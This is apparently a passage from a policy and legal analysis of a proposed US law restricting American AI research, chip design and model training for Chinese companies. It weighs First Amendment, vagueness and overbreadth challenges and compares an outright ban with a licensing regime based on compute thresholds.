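Courts have long treated technical help for a foreign company differently from publication. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), an American company had helped French firms make missile parts after the government refused it a licence. An appeals court said the export control law was constitutional if applied only to information directly related to weapons. If the information also had peaceful uses, prosecutors had to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, about the military purpose.

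A court would probably uphold a law against designing chips or training powerful models for a Chinese company that works with the army, because most such work is commercial activity, even though engineers write and talk while doing it. A rule against working for any Chinese company would be harder to justify, but courts have generally given Congress wide latitude over foreign trade and employment.

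A ban on posting research publicly would probably fail in court. The government would have to show why a paper that anyone can read does particular harm when it reaches China, and why a narrower rule wouldn't be enough.

Joint papers are the hardest case. They involve coordination with a foreign institution, like the training in *Humanitarian Law Project*, but the result is ordinary scientific speech. A court might uphold a ban on writing papers with a Chinese military university but strike it down for papers written with a medical school.

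The government has tried to restrict this kind of exchange before. In 2003 the Treasury Department told the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. The Treasury partly reversed itself the next year and, after publishers sued, issued a general licence allowing most editing and publishing with authors in embargoed countries. Congress had already exempted publications from most emergency economic sanctions, but that exemption wouldn't cover Hawley's research ban, because the ban would create a separate crime.

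### Would vague definitions sink the law?

The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair warning of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In 2015 the Supreme Court used this principle to strike down part of a sentencing law because judges couldn't agree on what counted as a "violent felony".

Hawley's definition of AI covers nearly all software, but that breadth doesn't necessarily make it vague. If the definition plainly includes a hospital's spreadsheet, the hospital has fair warning, even if including it is unreasonable. The bill is vaguer about companies "implicated in human rights abuses", a phrase it doesn't define. Gupta and Reddie suggest borrowing a definition from an existing law on foreign aid.

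A defendant whose own conduct is clearly illegal usually can't challenge a law as vague on the grounds that it is unclear how it applies to others. An engineer who trains language models for DeepSeek would therefore have trouble arguing that the bill is vague, while a professor who wrote a statistics paper with a colleague in Shanghai would have a better argument. The trade ban requires wilfulness, which makes it less likely that someone will go to prison for breaking it by mistake, but the research ban has no such requirement.

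Courts could still object to the bill's breadth because so much of what it covers is speech. Judges can strike down a whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may lawfully forbid. They usually prefer to interpret such a law narrowly or block only some uses of it, so the research ban might survive for paid work but not for publication. The litigation could take years, and a university with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants would probably end its Chinese collaborations long before a ruling.

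### A ban or a licence?

Congress could instead require US persons to get a licence for a short list of activities. These might include designing AI chips for Chinese companies, training models above a set size, or running the largest computing clusters. The law would exempt published research and ordinary open-source work. The ENFORCE Act would have given BIS power to write rules roughly like these.

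| | General ban | Licence for defined activities |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Nearly all AI work with Chinese institutions | Paid or directed work most likely to transfer rare skills |
| Misses | Chinese citizens who return home, published methods and secret advice | The same, plus help that falls outside the list or below the thresholds |
| Main cost | Lost researchers, joint papers and safety work | Paperwork, delays and too much discretion for officials |
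| In court | Weak on publication, stronger on paid work | Stronger, if it leaves publication alone |

A licence rule could start from the Treasury's investment-rule threshold of 10^25 training operations. If the aim is to limit American help, it makes little sense to bar Americans from investing in a company but let them build its next model, since an experienced engineer may help the company more than another investor's money.

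More companies will exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper, and a job applicant may not know how large an employer's models are. BIS could give people clear notice by publishing a list of companies that have crossed the threshold. A listed company could still hire Americans through a subsidiary in Singapore, so the rule would also have to cover indirect work for listed companies.

Licensing is also slow. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that several departments may have to review an application, which could delay research and raise costs for universities with many foreign students. It makes this argument against the ENFORCE Act, whose definitions it considers too broad, and favours controls with well-defined criteria. A short list of covered activities and an exemption for university research meant for publication would address much of this concern.

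Hawley's supporters might object that BIS can loosen a licensing policy quickly, as it did for the H200. Congress could prevent that by writing a presumption of denial into the statute. The licence requirement would then be almost a ban on engineers joining listed companies, and wilful violations could still mean prison. BIS could also issue a general licence for joint research on verification, so that American and Chinese scientists would not have to apply each time.
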